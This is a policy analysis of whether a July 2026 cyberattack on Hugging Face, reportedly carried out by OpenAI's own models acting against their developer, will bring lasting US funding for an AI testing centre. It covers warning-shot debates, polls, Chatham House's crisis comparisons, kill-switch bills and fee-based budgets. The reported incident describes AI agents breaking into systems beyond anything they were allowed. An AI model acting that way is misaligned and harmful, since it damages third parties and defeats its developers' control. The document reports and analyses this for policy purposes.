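By early December 2026 the attack on Hugging Face had led to hearings, bills and a new caucus, but no extra money for CAISSI. People who work on AI risk had argued for years about what would follow such a "warning shot", an incident short of catastrophe that could persuade people to act on a larger danger. Most of them were thinking of laws, especially laws that would slow AI development, so their arguments do not always apply to budgets.

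### Whether another shock is needed

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argued in an episode after the November midterms that another shock is needed to slow the race between AI companies. He wants the race to slow while their models are near human level, so that the companies have time to test and correct them. Donald Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat in the new Congress voted to override, 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives would have to join them. Wiblin credits Congress's present interest mainly to the Hugging Face attack and to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. He guesses that winning over Trump or two thirds of Congress will take another demonstration "at least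 as shocking".

The veto matters much less for funding. Wiblin suggests that Congress could put proper funding for CAISI into one of the bills that keep the government running, which a president can hardly veto without causing a shutdown. Trump's White House had also asked for $27 million for the centre, so he would have little reason to veto an increase of that size. The argument for another shock so applies to a law that slows AI companies down, and perhaps to a budget far larger than the White House wants, but not to a modest increase.

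Other people equally worried about AI think waiting for a shock is a mistake. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any disaster people survived would probably involve a weaker system, and they could easily learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies might say a more intelligent model would have seen through the trick.

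The supplement's historical example is COVID-19. Some biosecurity experts had warned for years about research that makes viruses more dangerous, and many scientists thought a laboratory accident might have caused the pandemic. Yet as of August 2025, such research continued around the world with few restrictions, and the subject had become more partisan.

Campaigners for a pause in AI development worry more about confusion over what caused an incident. In one of their hypothetical cases, an AI that controls hospital equipment kills several thousand patients in intensive care. The news comes out one hospital at a time, with one blaming a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. The campaigners also think it callous to hope for deaths that would make their work easier. They argue that people recognise a warning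 only if somebody has already explained the danger to them, and that this explanation is needed whether or not an incident comes.

The Hugging Face attack is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI admitted within a week of the first announcement that its own models were responsible. Some evidence still suggests that the public thinks first of misuse. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said the results showed that people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others.

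A more hopeful view is that concern will grow enough without a catastrophe. Its supporters point out that politicians could ignore most past dangers because their own lives were not at risk, whereas an AI disaster could kill them too. They expect politicians who understand this to treat AI like a possible war. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had exploded one, as the Manhattan Project shows, but Roosevelt approved that project in the middle of a war. The British government's £100 million for AI testing in 2023 is a better example, since no AI disaster came before it.

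The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 55% of Americans thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. Asked to choose, 73% put safe development ahead of staying in front of other countries. This widespread concern had not produced money for CAISSI by December, so it was not enough on its own, at least over a few months.

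Coxon's resignation is harder to classify. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report that three senators from both parties were working on an AI safety bill motivated largely by the resignation. The resignation harmed nobody, which suggests that a shock can change minds without doing damage. But it came about seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, when reporters and senators were already paying attention, so we can't know how much attention it would have received in a quiet year.

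People on every side of these disagreements want advocates to prepare, so the disagreements matter less in practice than they seem to. Wiblin wants advocates to draft good legislation now, before an incident makes everyone hurry. The sides differ more on timing. An advocate who expects a sudden opening might keep detailed proposals in reserve and avoid predictions that would damage their credibility today, while one who expects gradual change has less reason to hold back.

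### Scoring the Hugging Face attack

In August 2026, advocates of a halt to the most advanced AI development set out eight criteria for predicting whether a warning shot would lead to an effective response. They graded hypothetical incidents as a pass, a fail or uncertain. A pandemic caused with AI's help, for instance, would be shocking and sudden, but investigators might never establish that AI was involved.

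The table applies the criteria to the Hugging Face attack. The grades are judgements, and several could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

| Criterion | Question | Grade | Does a budget need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Will such an event happen? | Pass | Yes, if no other reason for funding is strong enough |
| Timely | Will it happen early enough to act on? | Uncertain | Yes, and early enough for the budget calendar |
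| Visceral | Will it make a strong impression? | Uncertain | It helps |
| Sudden | Will people experience it as a single moment? | Pass | It helps |
| Unexpected | Will it surprise people enough to change their minds? | Uncertain | It helps |
| Attribution | Will people see AI as the cause? | Pass | Yes, because the supposed cause affects who gets the money |
| Backlash | Will it turn people against AI development? | Uncertain | No |
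| Response available | Is a policy ready, with people to promote it? | Pass for rules, fail for a budget | Yes |

The attack meets the likelihood test because it happened. Whether it was timely depends on how much time is left. Wiblin cites growing evidence that AI companies could fully automate their research as soon as 2027. The first regular budget to follow the attack, for fiscal 2028, begins on 1 October 2027, more than 14 months after OpenAI's disclosure. If that automation happens in 2027, an increase that waits for the normal budget cycle may come too late to do much good. Congress could act sooner by adding money to the unfinished fiscal 2027 bills.

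Early news coverage was dramatic. In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes the *Wall Street Journal* calling the episode "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares" and the Associated Press invoking the *Terminator* films. But the attack did not interrupt any service that most people use.

Earlier cyberattacks suggest that this matters a great deal. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping and drivers queued to panic-buy petrol. A 2015 attack that cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours was technically more impressive, but few people outside the security profession remember it. An agent that broke into a hospital's appointment system would probably have alarmed more people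 than 700 agents breaking into a company that serves AI developers.

We cannot tell from the polls how strong an impression the attack made. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September. The September survey sampled 1,277 adults, and if the August sample was about the same size, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly four points. The August survey was also taken after the attack, so the comparison mostly reflects later events.

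The attack was sudden, since Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and OpenAI took responsibility five days later. It was less surprising, because the people who followed AI most closely had expected something like it. The Associated Press called it a "told-you-so moment". Jay Obernolte's figure for the American centre stayed at about $100 million a year after the attack.

The attack can be tied to AI almost as clearly as one could want. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) reports that OpenAI named two of its most capable models as responsible. A cyberattack on Minnesota water utilities the same month targeted a service much closer to ordinary life, but a month later nobody had confirmed whether AI was involved.

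Even so, people disagreed about whom to blame. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* describes a public split over whether OpenAI was apologising or advertising. It also quotes Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, who thought that talk of a model "going rogue" shifted the blame from the company to its product. The criterion requires only that people think AI was involved, which few of these critics seem to deny. Budgets depend more on what people think went wrong. Legislators who blame a careless company may prefer to make it pay damages, while those who blame hackers in general will fund cyber defence. Only those who think that advanced models are hard to control have a clear reason to pay for testing them.

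The public's reaction was closer to backlash than the government's was, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to argue for the speedy release of the model that had carried out the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

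*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, that House members had unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Obernolte's bill had already passed committee, but Roll Call reported in June that nobody could yet say how much money the centre needed. When the attack came, advocates had several bills ready but no costed plan for spending more money. They could have prepared one in advance, and it would probably have been easier to write than a bill on shutting down AI models.

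### Money without backlash

The advocates who wrote these criteria want to stop AI development, so they count an incident as a failure if it makes people want more AI. But such an incident can still bring money, because legislators will vote for spending if they think it will help, and an incident can persuade them as easily by making AI look powerful as by making it look dangerous. The anthrax letters, for example, led to far more spending on research into dangerous germs.

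Money prompted by an AI incident may go to something other than safety testing. An incident could increase at least three kinds of spending: defence against attacks that use AI, the government's own use of AI, and research into whether people can control advanced models. The first two have better-placed supporters than the third. Cyber defence has an established agency and an industry that sells to it. Using more AI appeals to the companies that build it and to the armed forces. In 2025, for example, after Anthropic disrupted a hacking campaign that had relied on its Claude model, it said that the abilities the hackers had exploited also made Claude crucial for defence.

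Much of the activity in Congress after the July attack followed this route. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes four bills to strengthen the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA. One would help federal agencies monitor the AI agents on their own networks and switch them off. Another would bring AI specialists into CISA, and a third would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, with no regulatory power. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House homeland security committee, said it was time "to ensure America leads in AI."

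Some Democrats also combined the two aims. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey called in one speech for compulsory government reviews of powerful models and for more money and staff for CISA. He argued that outside testing organisations could not replace the government because they lacked the capacity and the security clearances.

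Some of this money would make people safer, because better-defended hospitals and power stations would be harder for both criminals and runaway agents to break into. But it would pay for little work on why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Advocates who want money for that work have to explain, soon after the incident, why cyber defence is not enough.

A much worse incident might not help testing budgets either. Wiblin expects that a severe enough shock would make the public furious with AI companies, and that the slogan would be "ban superintelligence". A ban would need inspectors and a way to detect violations, but it would leave less reason to pay a government centre to test the next generation of models. Testing budgets may therefore gain most from an incident that frightens legislators but leaves them expecting AI development to continue.

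### Chatham House's three crises

Past crises offer some guide to which shocks lead to lasting change. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) compared the responses to three of them in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House published in March, four months before the attack on Hugging Face. They argue that rivalry between the United States and China, weak international institutions and the power of private companies make binding agreements on AI almost impossible in normal times. A crisis could briefly remove some of these obstacles, but whether the result is any good would depend on what governments had prepared.

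Their most successful case is the financial crisis of 2007–08, which wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset values. Banks were failing in all the major economies at once, so governments had similar reasons to cooperate. Officials understood how trouble spread from bank to bank, and central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to act. Some of the changes lasted. Governments created the Financial Stability Board, which still monitors the financial system, and international regulators agreed to make banks hold more capital. Regulators also score large banks on their importance to the system, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold extra capital. Poorer countries had little say in these rules, although the crisis hit them too.

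In May 2017 WannaCry, malicious software that locked users out of their files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted more than a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and cost the National Health Service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped it that evening by registering a web address. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which was new but trusted, helped coordinate the response, and the government then centralised its handling of cyber emergencies. Very little changed internationally, because no institution had the authority to act across borders.

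COVID-19 did far more harm than either. Official counts exceed 7 million deaths, and estimates of the total run from 19 to 36 million. Wilkinson and colleagues nevertheless treat it as the case to avoid repeating. Governments argued about where the virus had come from, experts' advice became a partisan matter, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything. The international agreement that followed lacks binding commitments, and in some cases any guidance, on several central points, including steady funding for preparedness.

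From these cases the authors conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to durable change when it meets four conditions:

- the problem is clear and hard to deny;
- it harms all the major powers about equally;
- it falls in a field where people already trust technical experts;
- institutions for coordinating a response already exist.

The Hugging Face attack meets the third condition best, since cybersecurity has recognised experts. People argued over who was to blame but not about whether the attack had happened. The direct harm fell on a single company, so China had no comparable loss to respond to. CAISSI existed, but it was small and had no permanent head. Wilkinson and colleagues had recommended that governments give such institutes a formal, funded role in emergencies before a crisis came.

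Their most important warning for budgets is that the window for action closes. Attention moves on, officials lose their temporary freedom to act, interest groups recover, or "a new crisis takes root". They do not say how long this takes. After the July attack, an election campaign took up part of the window, because the House was in recess from September until November.

When legislators came back, they faced a new scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia. It concerned a customer accused of smuggling Nvidia's chips to China, and the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former executive of that customer. According to Lau and colleagues, the scandal gave momentum to a bipartisan effort to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Members took the text from bills they had written before the scandal.

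Some political interest in AI safety remained four months after the Hugging Face breach. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House members who founded the caucus on 19 November cited the breach. Seven of the 26 were Republicans, despite the White House's opposition to regulation.

Wilkinson and colleagues ask whether governments changed their laws and institutions and do not follow budgets, so their evidence applies better to rules than to money. A rule that banks must hold more capital stays in force until somebody changes it, and the banks bear most of the cost, but a testing centre needs a new appropriation every year. Budgets can also grow when reform fails. COVID-19 is the paper's example of failure, yet it left the American agency that buys vaccines and drugs with a much larger budget.

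Gottheimer's bill shows that rules still need money. It would let a developer release a model if the government did not finish its review in time. If Congress passed the bill but gave the reviewers too few staff, companies could legally release models that nobody had finished checking.

Three well-known crises are also too few to prove that these four conditions cause success, though two nuclear accidents offer some support. Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 both received the highest severity rating, but governments agreed on two binding treaties within five months of Chernobyl and only a non-binding plan after Fukushima. Fallout from Chernobyl had spread across Europe, and the Soviet Union had tried to hide the accident, so other countries had an obvious reason to demand a duty to warn them. That duty already existed by 2011, which may be the simplest explanation for the weaker response.

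### Starting the money and keeping it

People debating warning shots often treat the decision to fund a programme and the later decisions to renew it as one event. Wiblin expects the days and weeks after the next shock to be decisive, which is plausible for passing a law or making a first large appropriation. None of the advocates' eight criteria concerns the third year or the tenth. The complaint that people will forget an incident is mostly about renewal. Someone can believe both that a shock would bring a lot of money at first and that little of it would last.

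In earlier programmes, a shock was neither necessary for getting money nor enough for keeping it. Energy research lost most of the money that the oil embargo had brought, while funding for the asteroid search began to grow before the Chelyabinsk meteor and kept growing.

A simple calculation shows how much renewal matters. Suppose an incident raises a centre's yearly budget by J, and in each later year Congress keeps a fraction r of the remaining increase. Over n years the centre receives this much above its old budget:

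J × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

Take a jump of $90 million, which would lift CAISSI from $10 million to Obernolte's $100 million. The numbers for r are only illustrations.

| What happens | Extra money over ten years |
|---|---|
| $90 million more, 70% of the increase kept each year | $292 million |
| $90 million more, 50% kept each year | $180 million |
| $20 million more, all of it kept | $200 million |

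If Congress halves the increase every year, a jump to $100 million is worth less over a decade than a steady rise to $30 million. The jump would also be harder to use well, because a centre whose budget fell from $100 million to about $21 million in three years would have to dismiss most of the specialists it had just recruited. Even this estimate favours the jump, since it assumes that the centre could spend $100 million sensibly in the first year.

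Repeated incidents could make up for some of the losses. If a new incident restored the full $90 million increase every five years, and Congress halved it each year in between, the centre would average about $35 million a year above its old budget. That would require a serious AI incident twice a decade, and it is a poor way to fund work that depends on experienced staff.

Later incidents may also have a different effect from earlier ones. They would confirm that the danger was real, but they would surprise people less. Armed drones are an example. Police used drones to drop tear gas in 2018 and again in 2024, and Ukrainian forces have taken a Russian position using only uncrewed machines. Each event drew some comment, but none led to a worldwide reaction. AI incidents may be following the same course, since Anthropic's disclosure of three breaches came only nine days after OpenAI's.

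Repeated incidents can do more if each one leaves an institution behind. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up and paid for its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. After Chernobyl, seven years later, plant operators around the world used it as a model for a global association. If CAISSI or the companies' new outside auditors gain experience and trust from the 2026 incidents, they will be better placed to use the next opportunity. But they would also be easier to blame, since legislators could reasonably ask after a second serious attack why a centre with ten times its old budget had not prevented it.

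## Rationales and funding arrangements that could last without an incident

If Congress halves an increase every year, an AI testing centre needs either a new shock every few years or a reason for funding that still applies in years without incidents. American politicians and campaigners already offer several such reasons, chiefly rivalry with China, national security and public concern. A good reason would also bring in money that pays for safety work.

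### Rivalry with China

Rivalry with another country can hold politicians' attention without a disaster every year, and rivalry with the Soviet Union kept American spending on atomic weapons high for decades. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion, which the committee describes as the largest yearly defence total in American history, adjusted for inflation. The statement lists China first among adversaries.

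AI testing can play a small part in the contest with China, because somebody has to measure how far behind Chinese models are. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the American lead was six to twelve months and that NIST's latest evaluation had found it growing.

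The same hearing showed that funding driven by rivalry goes to weapons first. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops drones and other uncrewed weapons, had $225 million in fiscal 2026. The administration was asking for $55 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much and 5,500 times CAISI's budget. When Senator Joni Ernst asked whether the rules on autonomous weapons were keeping pace, Michael answered that they "absolutely" needed updating. The $55 billion is only a request, but plans to fund these weapons were clearly moving faster than the rules.

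Politicians also use the rivalry with China as an argument against regulation. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, wants a national standard to replace state AI laws because she fears that America will regulate itself "into falling behind China", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Mentioning China doesn't guarantee money for civilian agencies either. The House bill that funds NIST includes a promise to counter "Communist China", but the bill's total falls by $670 million, to $77.3 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*.

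NASA's budget began to fall once politicians believed that the United States was winning the space race. Similarly, if government tests keep showing that the American lead in AI is growing, the case for funding more tests may weaken. If they show the lead shrinking, the more likely response is to speed up development.

Rivalry with China does support some work that makes AI safer. Rob Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is stealing the weights of American models, the numbers that make up a trained system, and nobody in Congress likes the idea. Michael complained that Chinese developers copy American models cheaply and remove their safeguards, which could leave the copies useful for making weapons. Rivalry would probably bring funding for security at AI companies and for tests of weapons-related abilities. It gives much less reason to study why a model disobeys its own developer.

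### What the word "security" gained and cost

In 2023, safety was a top concern for many governments, and OpenAI openly called for licensing of the most powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Washington think tank CSIS. The politics then turned against regulation. When the British government renamed its institute in February 2025, it focused the work on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and serious crime, and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its remit. The American centre lost the word "safety" from its name that June.

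The renaming may have saved the American centre. Donald Trump had revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and agencies created under the opposing party face several times the usual risk of closure. The new administration could more easily keep a body that tested AI for weapons risks. But the new name brought no extra money for almost a year, until the White House's request of April 2026. Britain's institute received its £240 million commitment after its renaming, but it was already the better funded of the two under its old name.

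Security work also tends to be secret, which makes public support harder to win. ABC News compares CAISSI with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets safety standards. CAISSI, however, has stopped publishing its findings.

A law could make some of this secrecy permanent. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a broad AI law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Under the draft, the public could not obtain information that companies share with the centre, and governments could not use it to regulate the company that supplied it. These protections would encourage companies to cooperate, but they would leave the centre with less evidence it could publish to justify its funding. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal activity, so the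 auditing rules based on it would not cover dangers from the Pentagon's lawful use of AI.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Public concern about AI has not faded the way Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle would suggest. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and it was still 50% in 2025.

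Most Americans also want more regulation. In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%) (cited in Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin said that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. He did not name the pollster, but the numbers match a Gallup survey of about 3,000 adults from spring 2025. In that survey, about 80% chose keeping rules for "AI safety and data security" even if development slows, and 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. If this is Wiblin's source, the result predates the attack on Hugging Face by more than a year, and some respondents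 may have been thinking of their personal data.

Wiblin also reported that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. The Reuters/Ipsos survey of September 2026 likewise found support for slowing development. All these questions were about rules and speed, and none covered whether people would pay for a testing centre or what they would give up for it.

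### What voters did in November 2026

People can tell a pollster that an issue matters without changing their vote over it. In NBC's exit poll for the midterm elections, 23% of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for the House, and another 33% called them a major factor. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026) reports that this total of 56% was the lowest of the five issues in the poll, compared with 90% for government corruption and 89% for the cost of living. Voters could call every issue important, so the poll does not show which one they would put first.

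An earlier survey helps to separate the two subjects that the exit poll combined. The researchers who wrote Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* surveyed 1,000 adults in August 2026 and found that 65% opposed building data centres in their communities. They then asked people to explain in their own words:

| Concern | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
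| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI and the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

About one person in eight therefore mentioned AI itself. AI's true influence may be larger. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good tended to oppose data centres, while those who expect it to help were more open to them. People who dislike AI may also give the most obvious practical objection instead. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, thinks data centres represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI as well as anger over energy prices.

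Whatever their motive, voters rejected the industry's position in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, though other trackers counted differently. A politician can satisfy these voters by opposing a data centre, which costs the federal government nothing. The same politician would get less credit for funding a laboratory in Washington's suburbs to test AI models, especially since county election results suggest that voters seldom reward spending on prevention. Public concern is more useful for protecting a testing budget from an open attack than for enlarging it.

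### Who would defend the money

A lasting budget needs people who would notice a cut and complain. AI companies might defend the centre's budget, since OpenAI has already asked for more money for it. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, says in Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that both large developers and safety advocates support outside audits. A respected public test could help a company sell its models to cautious customers, and a single federal test would be simpler than fifty state ones.

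The companies' support has come with limits on state regulation. Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, backed the June draft, which would have authorized $100 million a year for the centre and barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Unions and consumer groups attacked the clause on states. So did Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had lobbied for more money for the centre only weeks earlier. Its president, Brad Carson, called restricting states "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The clause divided the groups most likely to defend the centre's funding.

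A later proposal is an attempt to avoid this split. On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety plans and incident reports from developers and let states adopt stronger protections. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not mention funding for the government's part of the work.

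Universities and laboratories could form a broader base of support. NASA's contracts in many states helped to protect Apollo, and the June draft also proposed spreading some money across regions. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists up to eight "regionally diverse" AI centres at community colleges and technical schools, grants for institutions outside the top 100 recipients of federal research money, and a testing programme that would reimburse the national laboratories for their help.

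Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into 11 bills, because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The split made each part easier to approve, but it also separated the colleges' money from the rules on dangerous models. Colleges can now support their own bill without caring what happens to CAISSI. Congress could rebuild that link by paying universities in many states to do part of the testing. This would be somewhat less efficient, since the people who can do this work are concentrated in a few places.

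Private auditors would have the most direct stake. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would make each of the very largest developers hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess how it manages catastrophic risk. These firms would owe their income to the law, much as airlines that built new networks after 1978 had a stake in deregulation. But they would defend the audit requirement, and Congress might decide that a public centre was less necessary once they were doing the work.

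The choice between private and public testers is still open. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that only about five companies are at the frontier, so government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

The centre's staff would probably be weak defenders of its budget. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that he wants talented people to serve "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. Short stays help a government that cannot match private salaries, but they leave few employees whose careers depend on the budget. Former staff might still promote the centre from later jobs in companies and universities, just as wartime staff of the War Department influenced foreign policy for decades.

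Opponents would include other research programmes whose budgets are cut to fund the increase, as those for quantum and biotechnology research would have been under the April request. AI companies could join them as soon as testing delays a product or costs them money.

### A goal with no landing date

Apollo's deadline protected the program until the landing and then gave Congress a reason to stop funding it. AI safety has no such deadline, and as long as companies build new models, nobody can announce that the work is finished. That removes one common reason for ending a mission budget, but it also means nobody can point to a moment of success.

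The June draft does not solve this problem. It defines acceptable risk as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, a judgement that reasonable people could dispute for any model. It also gives the centre 27 duties. Some are central to safety, such as licensing auditors, while others are only distantly related to it, such as listing high-priority occupations for AI training. An even split of $100 million would give each duty $3.7 million. A long list of duties attracts supporters but makes it hard to tell whether the centre is doing its main job.

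A service standard would suit the work better than a goal that can be completed. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to review 90% of standard new-drug applications within ten months, and it can meet that target every year and still have work to do. An AI centre could promise to test every new model from the largest developers before release and to publish a summary within a month. Journalists could easily check whether it had kept the promise, since it would cover only about five companies. The danger is that a hurried centre could keep the promise by running shallow tests.

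### Arrangements that avoid or soften the yearly vote

Governments have several ways to protect spending from competition in the annual budget, but fewer of these remove the yearly vote than their supporters sometimes suggest.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Length of the promise | Do legislators still vote every year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission fees | Reactor owners and other licence holders | No end date | Yes |
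| Drug-review fees | Drug companies | Five years at a time | Yes |
| Project BioShield's reserve fund | Taxpayers | Ten years, 2004–2013 | No, but Congress could take money back |
| British spending settlement | Taxpayers | Usually three years or so | Yes, but Parliament almost never refuses |
| Must-pass bill | Taxpayers | Often one year | Yes |
| Fund in the June 2026 draft AI law | Large AI developers and licensed auditors | Three years | Not for the fees |

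### Fees from nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. Since 1990 the law has required it to recover most or nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. It charges by the hour for work on a specific plant or application, and it charges each licence holder a yearly fee, roughly $5 million for an operating power reactor. Congress still appropriates the Commission's budget each year, but the fees go to the Treasury and offset most of the cost. Cutting the Commission's budget therefore frees little money for other programmes, so Congress has much less reason to do it.

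The companies have the opposite incentive, because a smaller Commission would charge them less. They complained for years about paying for work that did not benefit them, and in 2019 Congress capped the yearly fee for reactors. Fees also depend on how many companies pay them. The United States had 104 operating reactors in 2012 and 94 in 2024, and each closure left fewer plants to share the Commission's fixed costs.

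An AI version would first need a licence or registration that companies could not do without. The companies could afford the fees. Five companies sharing $100 million a year would pay $20 million each. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines the top tier of developers partly by spending of at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so the fee would be at most about 0.6% of such a company's yearly AI spending. But if one of the five merged with another or left the market, the centre would lose a fifth of its income or have to raise the remaining companies' fees by a quarter. Each company would also have far more influence over the centre than one reactor owner has over the Commission.

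### Fees from drug companies

Drug-review fees began in 1992, when drug companies and patients were complaining that the FDA took too long to approve new medicines. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and the FDA commits to target review times. Approval times fell by roughly half over the following decade. Fees now pay for about two thirds of the FDA's review of human drugs.

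Two features of the system help it last. The FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a floor, which makes it harder to replace public money with company money. The law also expires every five years unless Congress renews it, and companies lobby for renewal because they do not want reviews to stop. In 2022 Congress renewed the law on the last day, as part of a continuing resolution. The current law expires at the end of September 2027.

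The drawback is that the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry. For the first ten years it could not use the fees to monitor drugs already on the market, because the companies were paying for faster reviews. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, which leaves the amount of harm uncertain, but the deadlines still create an incentive to hurry.

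Drug companies willingly pay for FDA review because they cannot sell a new drug until the agency approves it, so a faster review earns them money. An AI developer, by contrast, could release its model if the testing centre missed its deadline, both under the compulsory testing proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology examined and under Gottheimer's bill.

This weakens the financial incentive. A company that can release its model when the reviewers run late gains nothing by paying for more reviewers, and may benefit if there are too few. Drug-style fees would probably work only if the law barred a model's release until testing was finished. Such a law would make a slow or badly run centre more harmful, and would meet much stronger opposition from the industry and the White House.

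### The fund in the June draft

As written, the U.S. House of Representatives' June draft goes further than either older system. It would let the centre's director collect fees from licensed auditors and developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The fees would go into a separate Treasury account, and the centre could spend them "without further appropriation and without fiscal year limitation", including during a government shutdown or a long continuing resolution, when the rest of its budget might be frozen.

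The fund is less secure than it sounds. The director "may" charge fees, so a director who preferred a small centre could choose not to. The fees can only recover costs, so the centre would need appropriated money to get started. The director would have to set the fees by regulation, which can take a year or more, and the section would expire three years after enactment, so companies might pay for less than two years before Congress had to decide whether to renew it. Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act, which took over the draft's main safety rules, lists neither a fee nor a fund.

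Funding an agency outside the yearly appropriations process can also make it a target. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024, but it gave the bureau little protection from a hostile administration. In 2025 the bureau's acting director declined to draw a quarterly payment, and Congress then cut the maximum it could draw by nearly half.

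Some legislators might prefer to fund the centre from penalties, since the FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The centre's income would then fall when companies obeyed the law. The Crime Victims Fund, which pays for services to victims out of federal fines, illustrates the risk of depending on penalties. The Senate Appropriations Committee is worried enough about the fund's financial health to have told the Justice Department to keep reminding its lawyers that fines can go there.

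### A ten-year fund for vaccines

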